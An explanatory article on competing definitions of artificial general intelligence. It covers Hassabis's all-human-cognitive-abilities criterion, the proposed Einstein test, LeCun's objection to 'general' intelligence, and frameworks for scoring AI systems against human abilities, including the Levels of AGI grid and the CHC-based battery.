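# Definitions of AGI in use: all human cognitive abilities, automated AI research, and Nobel-level performance across fields

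## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at roughly the human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several AI companies name AGI as their goal, and forecasters publish dates for its arrival, but there is no generally agreed threshold for it. The dates differ partly because forecasters have different beliefs about the technology and partly because they are predicting different events.

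Three thresholds for AGI recur in current forecasts. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system that shows all the cognitive abilities humans have (the cognitive criterion). Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can act on its own (the Nobel-level criterion). Others look for AI that can do all, or nearly all, AI research and development without people (the research-automation criterion).

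### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing and automated military production would tempt rival states to strike first. He used the phrase for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any phase of industry or war, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do work that had previously required a human brain.

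The people who spread the term did not know of his paper. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and is now at Google DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other options less. "Strong AI" implied that other systems were weak, which seemed wrong for a system as good at chess as IBM's Deep Blue, and philosophers already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds.

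The word "general" was also a criticism of other AI researchers. According to the journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the term AGI united a small group who had kept going through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a low point for the field, and who thought their colleagues had stopped aiming at thinking machines. The group did not see human ability as the final goal, and Goertzel told Musser that the human level "is an arbitrary point". The definition in his and Pennachin's book, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) quote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, covers self-understanding, autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve unforeseen ones. It does not mention jobs or make a comparison with human performance, both of which are central to Gubrud's definition. The term therefore had two quite different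 meanings almost from the start.

### The choices inside a definition

A definition of AGI has to settle six matters, explicitly or by omission: how many tasks count, how well the system must do them, whether it must work on its own, how fast and cheap it must be, whether it needs physical skill, and whether it can be a set of systems or must be a single model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds that the everyday definition "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. If nobody specifies these beforehand, a company with a new system can choose them afterwards to suit its results.

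Breadth and level are the easiest two to confuse. A pocket calculator has a very high level but almost no breadth, since it divides nine-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive but can do nothing outside arithmetic. An early chatbot, such as one running on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model of 2020, had a lot of breadth at a low level. It could attempt a letter, a summary, a translation or a joke, often badly, and it got many sums wrong. Musser draws the same contrast. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president Musser interviewed, counts only breadth, and so holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He also observes that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, which is a claim about level.

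Definitions of AGI usually require a system to match humans at either "all" or "most" tasks. A single lasting gap disqualifies a system if the requirement is "all". If it is "most", a system can do very badly at a sizeable minority of tasks and still qualify, and someone has to decide whether to count by number of tasks, hours of work or wages. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" intelligence has no standard set of tasks and no agreed way of adding abilities together, so it cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That seems right about the phrase on its own, but the objection is weaker against a definition that states its comparison group. Burnell and colleagues, for example, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a convention that other people can test systems against.

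A definition also has to specify what level of human performance an AI must match. The typical adult, the educated adult, the expert and the best human in each field are four different standards, and no person meets the last in every field. An AI that matched the best physicist at physics, the best lawyer at law and the best translator at translation would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived, even though it only equaled a human in each field.

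These settings can change while the label stays the same. Surveys of AI researchers, for example, have defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in different ways. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016, it meant machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. In the large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, it meant unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second definition sets a higher bar for both scope and performance and adds cost, so it would be a mistake to compare the two surveys' forecast dates as if they were for the same event.

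People most easily leave unstated whether AGI must be autonomous. Goertzel and Pennachin required self-control, and OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems". Aguilera Briones takes no position on the requirement but objects to leaving it unspecified, because a judge then cannot tell whether a good performance still counts when a person had to prompt the system carefully to get it.

Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from their list of cognitive abilities, since it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. Speed still affects how useful a system is, and they compare one that fixes a programming bug in a minute with one that needs six hours. A system's cost can also determine which definitions it meets. A machine that did every task better than people, but cost ten times their wages, would meet the cognitive criterion but not the 2023 survey's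 definition of HLMI.

Definitions of AGI also differ on whether to include physical skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) excludes physical tasks and uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that cover them. Burnell and colleagues, however, list motor control, including control of a robot's moving parts, among cognitive abilities. A forecaster who expects robots to trail software by ten years will want to know which list applies before predicting when AGI will arrive.

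The last choice is what to test. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this makes a model seem to gain intelligence when an engineer attaches a tool to it, much as a person might with a computer to hand, and that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search. Some definitions also accept a collection of systems, so whether a company has AGI can depend on whether its systems are counted together. For example, a company's theorem prover, weather model, warehouse robot and chatbot might together cover a wide range of human work, though none of them comes close alone.

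### What it means for AGI to arrive

Even a complete definition of AGI leaves its arrival date ambiguous, because "arrival" can refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues separate three. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. The second is deployment, when people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third begins when AI has large, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states.

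In their example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in 2029 that passes the researcher's test. For some years it is expensive to run, and regulators keep it out of certain professions. Firms that buy it have to reorganise around it, and they do so slowly. Employment figures start to shift noticeably in 2045. Both forecasters were right, because the researcher was predicting the first stage and the economist the third.

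The gap need not be that long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification trailed its first adoption by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. So even after the researcher and the economist clear up their verbal disagreement, they may still disagree about how long the later stages take. The RAND team also concludes that people with similar training, looking at the same data under the same definition, often reach very different dates. This is a judgement on existing forecasts, not a finding from new data, and language models did most of the drafting, which the team directed and checked. Still, it is a reason not to expect better definitions to make the forecasts converge.

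Forecasters often express a date as a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The remaining half of the probability covers later dates and can include "never". In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047 and a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Two people with the same median may prepare for quite different futures if one is nearly sure of the decade and the other spreads the probability over a century. When an executive says "AGI by 2030" without giving a probability, listeners cannot tell whether the executive thinks AGI by then is nearly certain, thinks it is as likely as not, or only hopes for it.

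### Jaggedness

The choice of tasks matters largely because AI improves unevenly. This unevenness is called jaggedness: AI can be superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the term to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that how hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

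Morris and colleagues measure how uneven a system's abilities are, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 13.2. The human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.5, so the model was (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above average, in about the top 3 per cent. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41 per cent against a human average of 64.2 and a standard deviation of 22.8. That is 1.02 standard deviations below average, in about the bottom 16 per cent. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these standardized scores across all the tasks, after capping extreme values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index is 1.50; a system with the same standing relative to humans on every task would get 0. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored a little higher in mathematics and much higher on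 the puzzles, so the index fell to 0.91.

Two tasks are far too few to show that AI in general is becoming smoother, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. The example also involves one of the choices described above, which is whom to compare AI with. They describe the people in the mathematics comparison as experts, while the puzzle comparison uses an ordinary human average. The mathematics spike would presumably be taller if the comparison were with the general public.

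People are uneven too. Morris and colleagues allow for this by comparing the model with groups of people, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the group would count as smooth. It is less clear why models have such a different pattern. Mineault and Griffiths (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, propose that some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, and that models learn them poorly because their training data is mostly a record of behaviour. If that is correct, the weak spots could persist until developers collect other kinds of data. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they concede that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked.

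The three criteria depend on different parts of a system's range of abilities. The cognitive criterion depends on the weakest, because one missing ability is enough to fail it. The Nobel-level criterion requires exceptional ability in most of the relevant fields, but a system can fall short in the rest. Research automation requires only the abilities that AI research uses, and a system might have all of those while still failing at something a child can do. The more unevenly abilities improve, the further apart the dates on which the three criteria are met can be.

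## All human cognitive abilities: Hassabis's definition

Demis Hassabis explained the cognitive criterion most fully on 17 February 2026, in a public conversation at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru. According to IISc's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026), he defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can". He said he had used this definition since he began working on the subject 20 to 30 years earlier. Some newspapers, including Asia Business Daily in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), place the remarks at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi the same week. He gave a keynote there on 19 February, but Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), contains no definition of AGI.

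He had used almost the same words in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he added "and I mean all". Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that he included the highest levels of creativity that people admire in scientists and artists. By Hassabis's account, the definition goes back at least to the founding of DeepMind. In a talk at MIT on 3 December 2026, he recalled that the founders had drawn up a 20-year plan in 2010 to build general AI with all human cognitive abilities. 虎嗅网 published an edited Chinese transcript of the talk, *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026).

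His reason for the definition comes from neuroscience. He said in Bengaluru that the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, perhaps the only one in the universe. Anyone trying to build general intelligence therefore has a single working example to learn from. He said this was partly why he studied the brain. Zewe (2026) notes in *What does it mean to be a scientist* that Hassabis was once a postdoctoral researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research.

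Even if the brain is the only example of general intelligence, AGI may not need everything the brain does. Flying animals were once the only proof that something heavier than air could fly under its own power, but aeroplanes do not flap their wings. The argument for requiring every human cognitive ability therefore needs another premise, that nobody yet knows which of the brain's abilities make it general. If so, anyone who drops an ability because it looks minor or because current systems lack it may be dropping the one that matters, so it is safer to require them all. Hassabis accepts that this is "quite a high bar", since a tester would in effect have to check everything that people can do with their brains.

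### The case for a high bar

A company cannot easily claim to have reached AGI under this definition, because a critic can answer by pointing to one thing that human minds do and the system cannot. In a January 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology, which heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* summarises, Hassabis warned against using AGI as a marketing term and criticised OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman. Altman had already claimed, as Kahn reports, that the industry was beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence.

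Hassabis is not a neutral judge, because Google competes with OpenAI. But his definition also excluded his own company's products. At Davos he said that current systems, which include Google's Gemini models, were "nowhere near" AGI.

Under this definition, great strength in one area also can't make up for a weakness in another. Hassabis's example in Bengaluru was that AI systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad yet failed at fairly simple mathematics problems posed in a certain way. An average over many tests could hide such failures. They would appear in use, because a system that works alone for days will sooner or later meet the kind of problem it gets wrong, and no one may be there to notice.

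Finally, the definition covers original thought, which tests built from existing exams and jobs tend to miss because they use questions that somebody has already asked. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI would benefit humanity when it produced new breakthroughs. He said it would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures itself, like a new Einstein, or do the equivalent in art, like a new Picasso or Mozart, and that solving an equation or settling a conjecture would not be enough.

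### What Hassabis says is missing

Hassabis has often named abilities that AI still lacks. The table compares what he said on four occasions: a January 2025 interview, which the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes at length; his January 2026 appearances at Davos, as Kahn and heise report them; the February 2026 conversation in Bengaluru; and the December 2026 MIT talk.

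| Ability | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 | Feb 2026 | Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing new hypotheses, or originality | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Consistency across tasks | missing | – | missing | missing |
| Long-term or hierarchical planning | missing | missing | missing | – |
| Long-term memory or continual learning | missing | missing | missing | – |
| Better reasoning | missing | missing | – | – |
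| Learning from a few examples | – | missing | – | – |
| Efficient use of context | – | missing | – | – |

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience. A language model does most of its learning before release. It can search the internet during a conversation, but what it finds does not change the model, and it starts the next session without that information. Hassabis called this a "goldfish brain". Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into steps, and those steps into smaller ones. Context is the text that a model can take in at once. Hassabis said that the brain attends to what is important, while a model processes everything in its context equally, which is wasteful and expensive.

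By December the list had come down to two core gaps, consistency and originality. Systems that did very well on some hard tasks still made basic errors. On originality, Hassabis distinguished the ability to think of a question from the ability to answer it. He said at MIT that it is often much harder to pose something like the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, than to prove it. He also acknowledged what AI could already do, describing recent breakthroughs in mathematics as a sign that the "singularity" was near.

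Hassabis and his colleagues gave a similar account in September, when Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Its directors are Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Their launch essay, as reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but "we expect those gaps to be ...". A French report, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), quotes them as conceding that the technology still lacks consistency and creativity. Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived.

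A blank in the table does not necessarily mean that the problem has been solved. Hassabis was speaking to general audiences, he did not say that AI had mastered planning or continual learning, and a model's forgetting what it learned yesterday might count as a form of inconsistency. Still, he mentioned reasoning first in January 2025 and no longer listed it about a year later, which fits the progress in mathematics.

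The forum post raises a different doubt: in the January 2025 interview, Hassabis gave a long list of unsolved problems and immediately afterwards said AGI was a few years away, and the post's author could not see how both could be right. Researchers had worked on most of these problems for decades (papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning date from the early 1990s), and Hassabis seemed unsure whether the list was complete. The post's author suggested asking forecasters to date each ability separately, and guessed that they would then predict later dates for AGI. The shorter list of December 2026 counts somewhat in Hassabis's favour. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October he expected AGI within two to three years. But every list has included originality, which is also the item for which progress is hardest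 to measure.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis's proposed test for AGI has become known as the Einstein test. The tester picks a date shortly before a great discovery, trains a new model only on text written before that date, and checks whether the model can make the discovery itself. An existing model would not work because its training data already includes the discovery.

There are two versions of this test. In Bengaluru, Hassabis proposed a cutoff of 1911 and asked whether the system could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. (The IISc transcript mistakenly dates the theory to 1950 instead of 1915.) In the other, the system must come up with special relativity, the 1905 theory that the speed of light is the same for all observers and that measurements of time and distance depend on motion. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes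 this version, with a cutoff before 1905, in its account of Hassabis's remarks at Google's I/O conference in May 2026, where he said that current systems "clearly can't" do it. Some accounts give the cutoff as 1901 and the target as Einstein's 1905 papers, which also dealt with light quanta and the motion of small particles in liquids.

The two cutoffs make for rather different tests. *The 1911 Test*, from gentic.news, points out that by 1911 physicists already had special relativity and knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein had also published his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used it to argue that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore be trained on Einstein's first steps toward general relativity and would have to complete the theory, which still required formidable mathematics. A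 model with the earlier cutoff would have to come up with those first steps as well.

The later version is easier to mark. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives that figure without any adjustable constant, so a tester could check whether the model's theory does too. Special relativity has no such check, because Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory, which kept the ether that physicists thought carried light, makes the same predictions in its finished form. The tester would have to judge how the model explained the equations to tell whether it had found Einstein's theory or Lorentz's.

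Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has already tried a small version of this. Mentat reports that he spent about a month training a model on roughly 22 billion words of pre-1900 text and period physics, then gave it experimental data from the time. At one point the model concluded from experiments on light that light "must be composed of disconnected parts", which is close to the idea of light quanta. It also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. Hla attributed the near misses to "sophisticated plausibility matching rather than genuine physical intuition".

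That result is weak evidence of what a large model could do, because 22 billion words is very little text by current standards. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is 500 times as much. The shortage is hard to fix, because people before 1911 wrote a limited amount and not all of it survives. Einstein had read far less than Hla's model was trained on. Hassabis himself said at the New Delhi summit that the brain learns from much less data and "doesn't need the entire internet", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*. A model could therefore fail the Einstein test either because it lacks originality or because it needs more text than the period left behind to become competent at physics at all, and the failure would not show which.

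Later knowledge can also leak into the test. A scan of an old book may include a modern preface or an editor's footnote, and libraries sometimes misdate their holdings. If the developers use a present-day model to write the examples that teach the old-text model to answer questions, those examples may contain modern ideas. The most awkward leak comes from the tester's choice of data. In 1900 nobody knew which of hundreds of odd experimental results would matter. A tester who gives the model the famous ones has already done some of the work of choosing the question, which Hassabis considers the hardest part of science.

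He calls that skill taste, a mixture of intuition and creativity, and he doubts that anyone can acquire it passively. In Bengaluru he said that AI systems would probably need to experiment actively, as graduate students do. Govindan Rangarajan, IISc's director, added that training models on people's ratings of their answers pulls the models towards the average, and suggested that a model might instead serve as apprentice to one master scientist. If they are right, we should expect a model that has only read old books to fail, because it lacks the training that Hassabis thinks a discoverer needs.

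The test also relies on one discovery. A tester who already knows relativity could run the model a million times and easily pick out the one answer that resembles it. Further historical cases would help, and Hassabis has mentioned a test outside science, whether a system could invent the game of Go. Even a clean pass would show originality in physics but not consistency or long-term planning. A fail would prove less than it seems to, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity. The test is best used to check originality, the one ability that ordinary benchmarks leave out. It is too limited to be the true test for "a full AGI system" that Hassabis describes.

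### "All" and "human"

Under Hassabis's definition, an AI that lacks even one human cognitive ability is not AGI, so forecasts depend heavily on whether the abilities will arrive together. Suppose human cognition consists of twenty abilities and AI has a 95 per cent chance of acquiring each by 2030. If the chances are independent, the probability that it has all twenty by then is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If one advance would bring them all, the probability is 95 per cent. Two people who agree on the odds for every ability can therefore disagree widely about the odds of AGI by 2030.

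A veto also leads to odd results. A person with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories, much like Hassabis's goldfish-brained model, but few would deny that the person has general intelligence. People also lack the consistency he wants from AGI. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many university students say the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Hassabis could reply that people make fewer such mistakes, or can correct them when someone points them out, but his requirement would then be a rate of error, which he has not specified.

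"Human" is harder to interpret, because the definition does not specify a level of human performance. Hassabis leans towards the highest level, which includes Einstein's physics and Mozart's music. He said in Bengaluru that AGI must be capable of "all the things humans can do with this brain architecture", which would include Einstein's work because his brain had the same basic architecture as everyone else's.

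This somewhat weakens Hassabis's argument from the brain. Einstein and Mozart prove that human brains can discover relativity and write *Don Giovanni*, but no single brain has done both, so there is no existence proof for a system that can do everything on the list. One might answer that the same architecture could have learned either skill, and that life is too short to learn both, a limit that doesn't apply to a machine. That answer seems fair, but it changes the standard from what humans do to what a human could do with several lifetimes of training.

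A group of AI systems might fit such a standard more naturally, since it takes a society of people to supply both an Einstein and a Mozart. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. They published the essay with the DeepMind Institute, which presents its essays as their authors' own views. Hassabis's definition refers only to "a system", and it is not obvious whether a society of agents would count as one.

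In *The arrival of AGI* (2025), an episode of DeepMind's podcast, Legg deals with the ambiguity by describing levels that run from "minimal AGI" to "full AGI". Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including what only exceptional people achieve. Hassabis's examples of missing originality all concern full AGI, while the basic errors he complains about would disqualify a system even from minimal AGI. If a forecaster predicts "human-level" AI without saying which of the two they mean, the date could be right for one and years off for the other.

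### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees with Hassabis about both the technology and the word "general". LeCun thinks that language models will never lead to human-level intelligence, whereas Hassabis regards models like Gemini as part of the shortest path to it and thinks that one or two more breakthroughs may be enough. LeCun said at Davos that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, and that they would need a "world model" to do so. The forum post reports that Hassabis has also said that AGI needs world models.

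The dispute over the word began in December 2025, when LeCun argued on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist because human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are good at getting around in the physical world and dealing with one another because they evolved to do so, but are bad at chess. In his view, people think their intelligence is general only because they never think of the problems they can't solve.

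Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the brain is general because its architecture could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

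LeCun answered that the disagreement was mostly about vocabulary, and he supported his side with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the nerve can carry 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and 32 bits describe each one, describing the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits. All possible brains together could therefore perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of the tasks, a vanishingly small share.

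The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks are random lists of answers that nobody would ever want to produce, so being unable to perform them is specialisation only in a weak sense. Hassabis's appeal to what the brain could compute in principle is too permissive, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and no one would call it a general intelligence. People's generality must have to do with how quickly they learn to solve the problems that the world actually presents.

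Hassabis's definition compares AI with people, so it does not depend on whether he or LeCun is right about human intelligence being general. But his reason for the definition is weaker if LeCun is right. The brain would then prove only that human intelligence is possible, and a system that matched the brain in every respect would be human-level without being general.

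## Scoring AI against the range of human abilities

Hassabis's definition requires every human cognitive ability but doesn't list them. Scoring a system against it requires deciding what the abilities are, how to test each one, and what to conclude when a system passes some tests and fails others. Google DeepMind researchers published two frameworks for this, in 2023 and 2026. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published another, the only one of the three that gives real models a percentage score.

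### A grid of levels

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid. It rates a system's performance separately from its generality, which is either narrow or general. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the performance levels, an "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better; "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults; and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

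AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as Virtuoso but narrow. The general systems of about 2024 had reached only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). With the grid, people could describe a chatbot as more general than AlphaGo but much worse at what it did, without deciding whether either was "really" intelligent. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also count a system as qualifying once it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it.

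The grid does not quite measure the cognitive criterion, however, because a general system only has to perform at the required percentile across *most* tasks. It can be rated Competent, or even Virtuoso, while lacking an ability entirely. But the standard is also stricter than it looks, because no single person is as good as the median skilled adult at most tasks. The framework also left open which tasks to use, so two testers could place the same system at different levels.

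### A test battery from psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which many psychologists use to classify human mental abilities.

CHC theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis, in which psychologists give many tests to large numbers of people and look for scores that rise and fall together. They infer a common ability if, for example, people who do well at one kind of memory test also tend to do well at several others. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it.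 Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, is a co-author of the AGI paper.

An existing theory has the advantage that nobody designed it to make a particular AI system look good or bad. Aguilera Briones points out that a company cannot pass by choosing the areas where its system excels, because the ten domains were fixed in advance. But this advantage does not extend to the choices Hendrycks and his co-authors made in applying the theory to machines, such as how to adapt the tests and how much each domain should count.

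"A Definition of AGI" describes tasks and gives sample questions rather than supplying a dataset, and anyone can do the marking, using the best tests available at the time. One sample question asks whether Mary, who picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket, is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Another task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". A good result on an existing benchmark is usually necessary but not sufficient, since a model can do well on a set of questions without having mastered the task. The paper recommends rewording questions to catch models that have trained on them. Because the method is flexible, different markers can give the same system different scores, a drawback that Hendrycks and his co-authors accept.

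Each domain is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage, and 100 per cent means AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
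| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

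Most of GPT-5's gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories. The memory tests resemble things people do without thinking, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or applying a formatting rule a colleague explained earlier in the week. Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements produced as if from memory.

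These figures are out of date, so 57 per cent does not measure how far AI has come today. In August 2026, the project website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no newer model seems to have a published score from the same tests. Later systems have results on many other benchmarks, but those don't supply the missing scores. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had not been directly evaluated on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, even though OpenAI's president and Nvidia's CEO had both said that AGI was here.

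The 100 per cent mark is also harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. The paper says it represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, and that a college degree would not be enough. A history professor who has no sense of rhythm and remembers little calculus would fall short. Hendrycks and his co-authors did not give the whole battery to a sample of educated adults, so nobody knows what they would score.

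### Profiles measured against people

In DeepMind's framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues tried to fix this by testing people as well. They start from almost exactly Hassabis's wording, a system "capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities that humans have", and divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the rest.

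Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that the developers have never seen and an outside party has checked. A representative sample of adults then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and report the ten results as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues deliberately give no total score. They write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". This standard is much closer to Hassabis's requirement of "all" human cognitive abilities than the 2023 grid or the 2025 score is.

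A definition of AGI that covers all human cognitive abilities still leaves open how far up the human range the system must be. Burnell and colleagues describe two possible profiles, one above the human median on all ten faculties and the other at the 99th percentile on all ten. Even the first is well above an average person. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Human abilities tend to be correlated, and if scores on each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 (and followed a normal distribution), the proportion would be one in eleven. Most people would therefore fail a test that requires above-median ability on all ten faculties, and practically everyone would fail one that requires the 99th percentile.

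Two other gaps in the framework concern creativity and consistency, the abilities that Hassabis most often says AI systems lack. Creativity is not one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that it is hard to judge objectively, and they cover it indirectly through flexible thinking, knowledge and problem solving. A system could therefore have an excellent profile without ever posing an original scientific question. The framework treats inconsistency mainly as a source of statistical uncertainty. It advises testers to measure the spread in a system's results, because the same system can perform very differently when it repeats a task. Hassabis regards that spread as a defect in the system. To capture this defect, a profile would have to report how often the system fails at things it can usually do, alongside its overall score.

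The framework has no results for real systems yet, only profiles of hypothetical ones. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly announced the framework on Google's blog, they also launched a competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to build the missing evaluations.

### Adding up the scores

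A system that scores 100 per cent in nine of Hendrycks's ten domains and zero in the tenth, long-term memory storage, would average 90 per cent and appear close to AGI, even though it would forget each day's work overnight. *A Definition of AGI* gives this example, warns that the system would have a form of amnesia, and therefore recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Other ways of combining the scores give very different results. The minimum is the lowest of the ten scores. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and low scores reduce it even more. The table shows the result under each rule as memory improves and the other nine domains stay at 100 per cent.

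| Memory score | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

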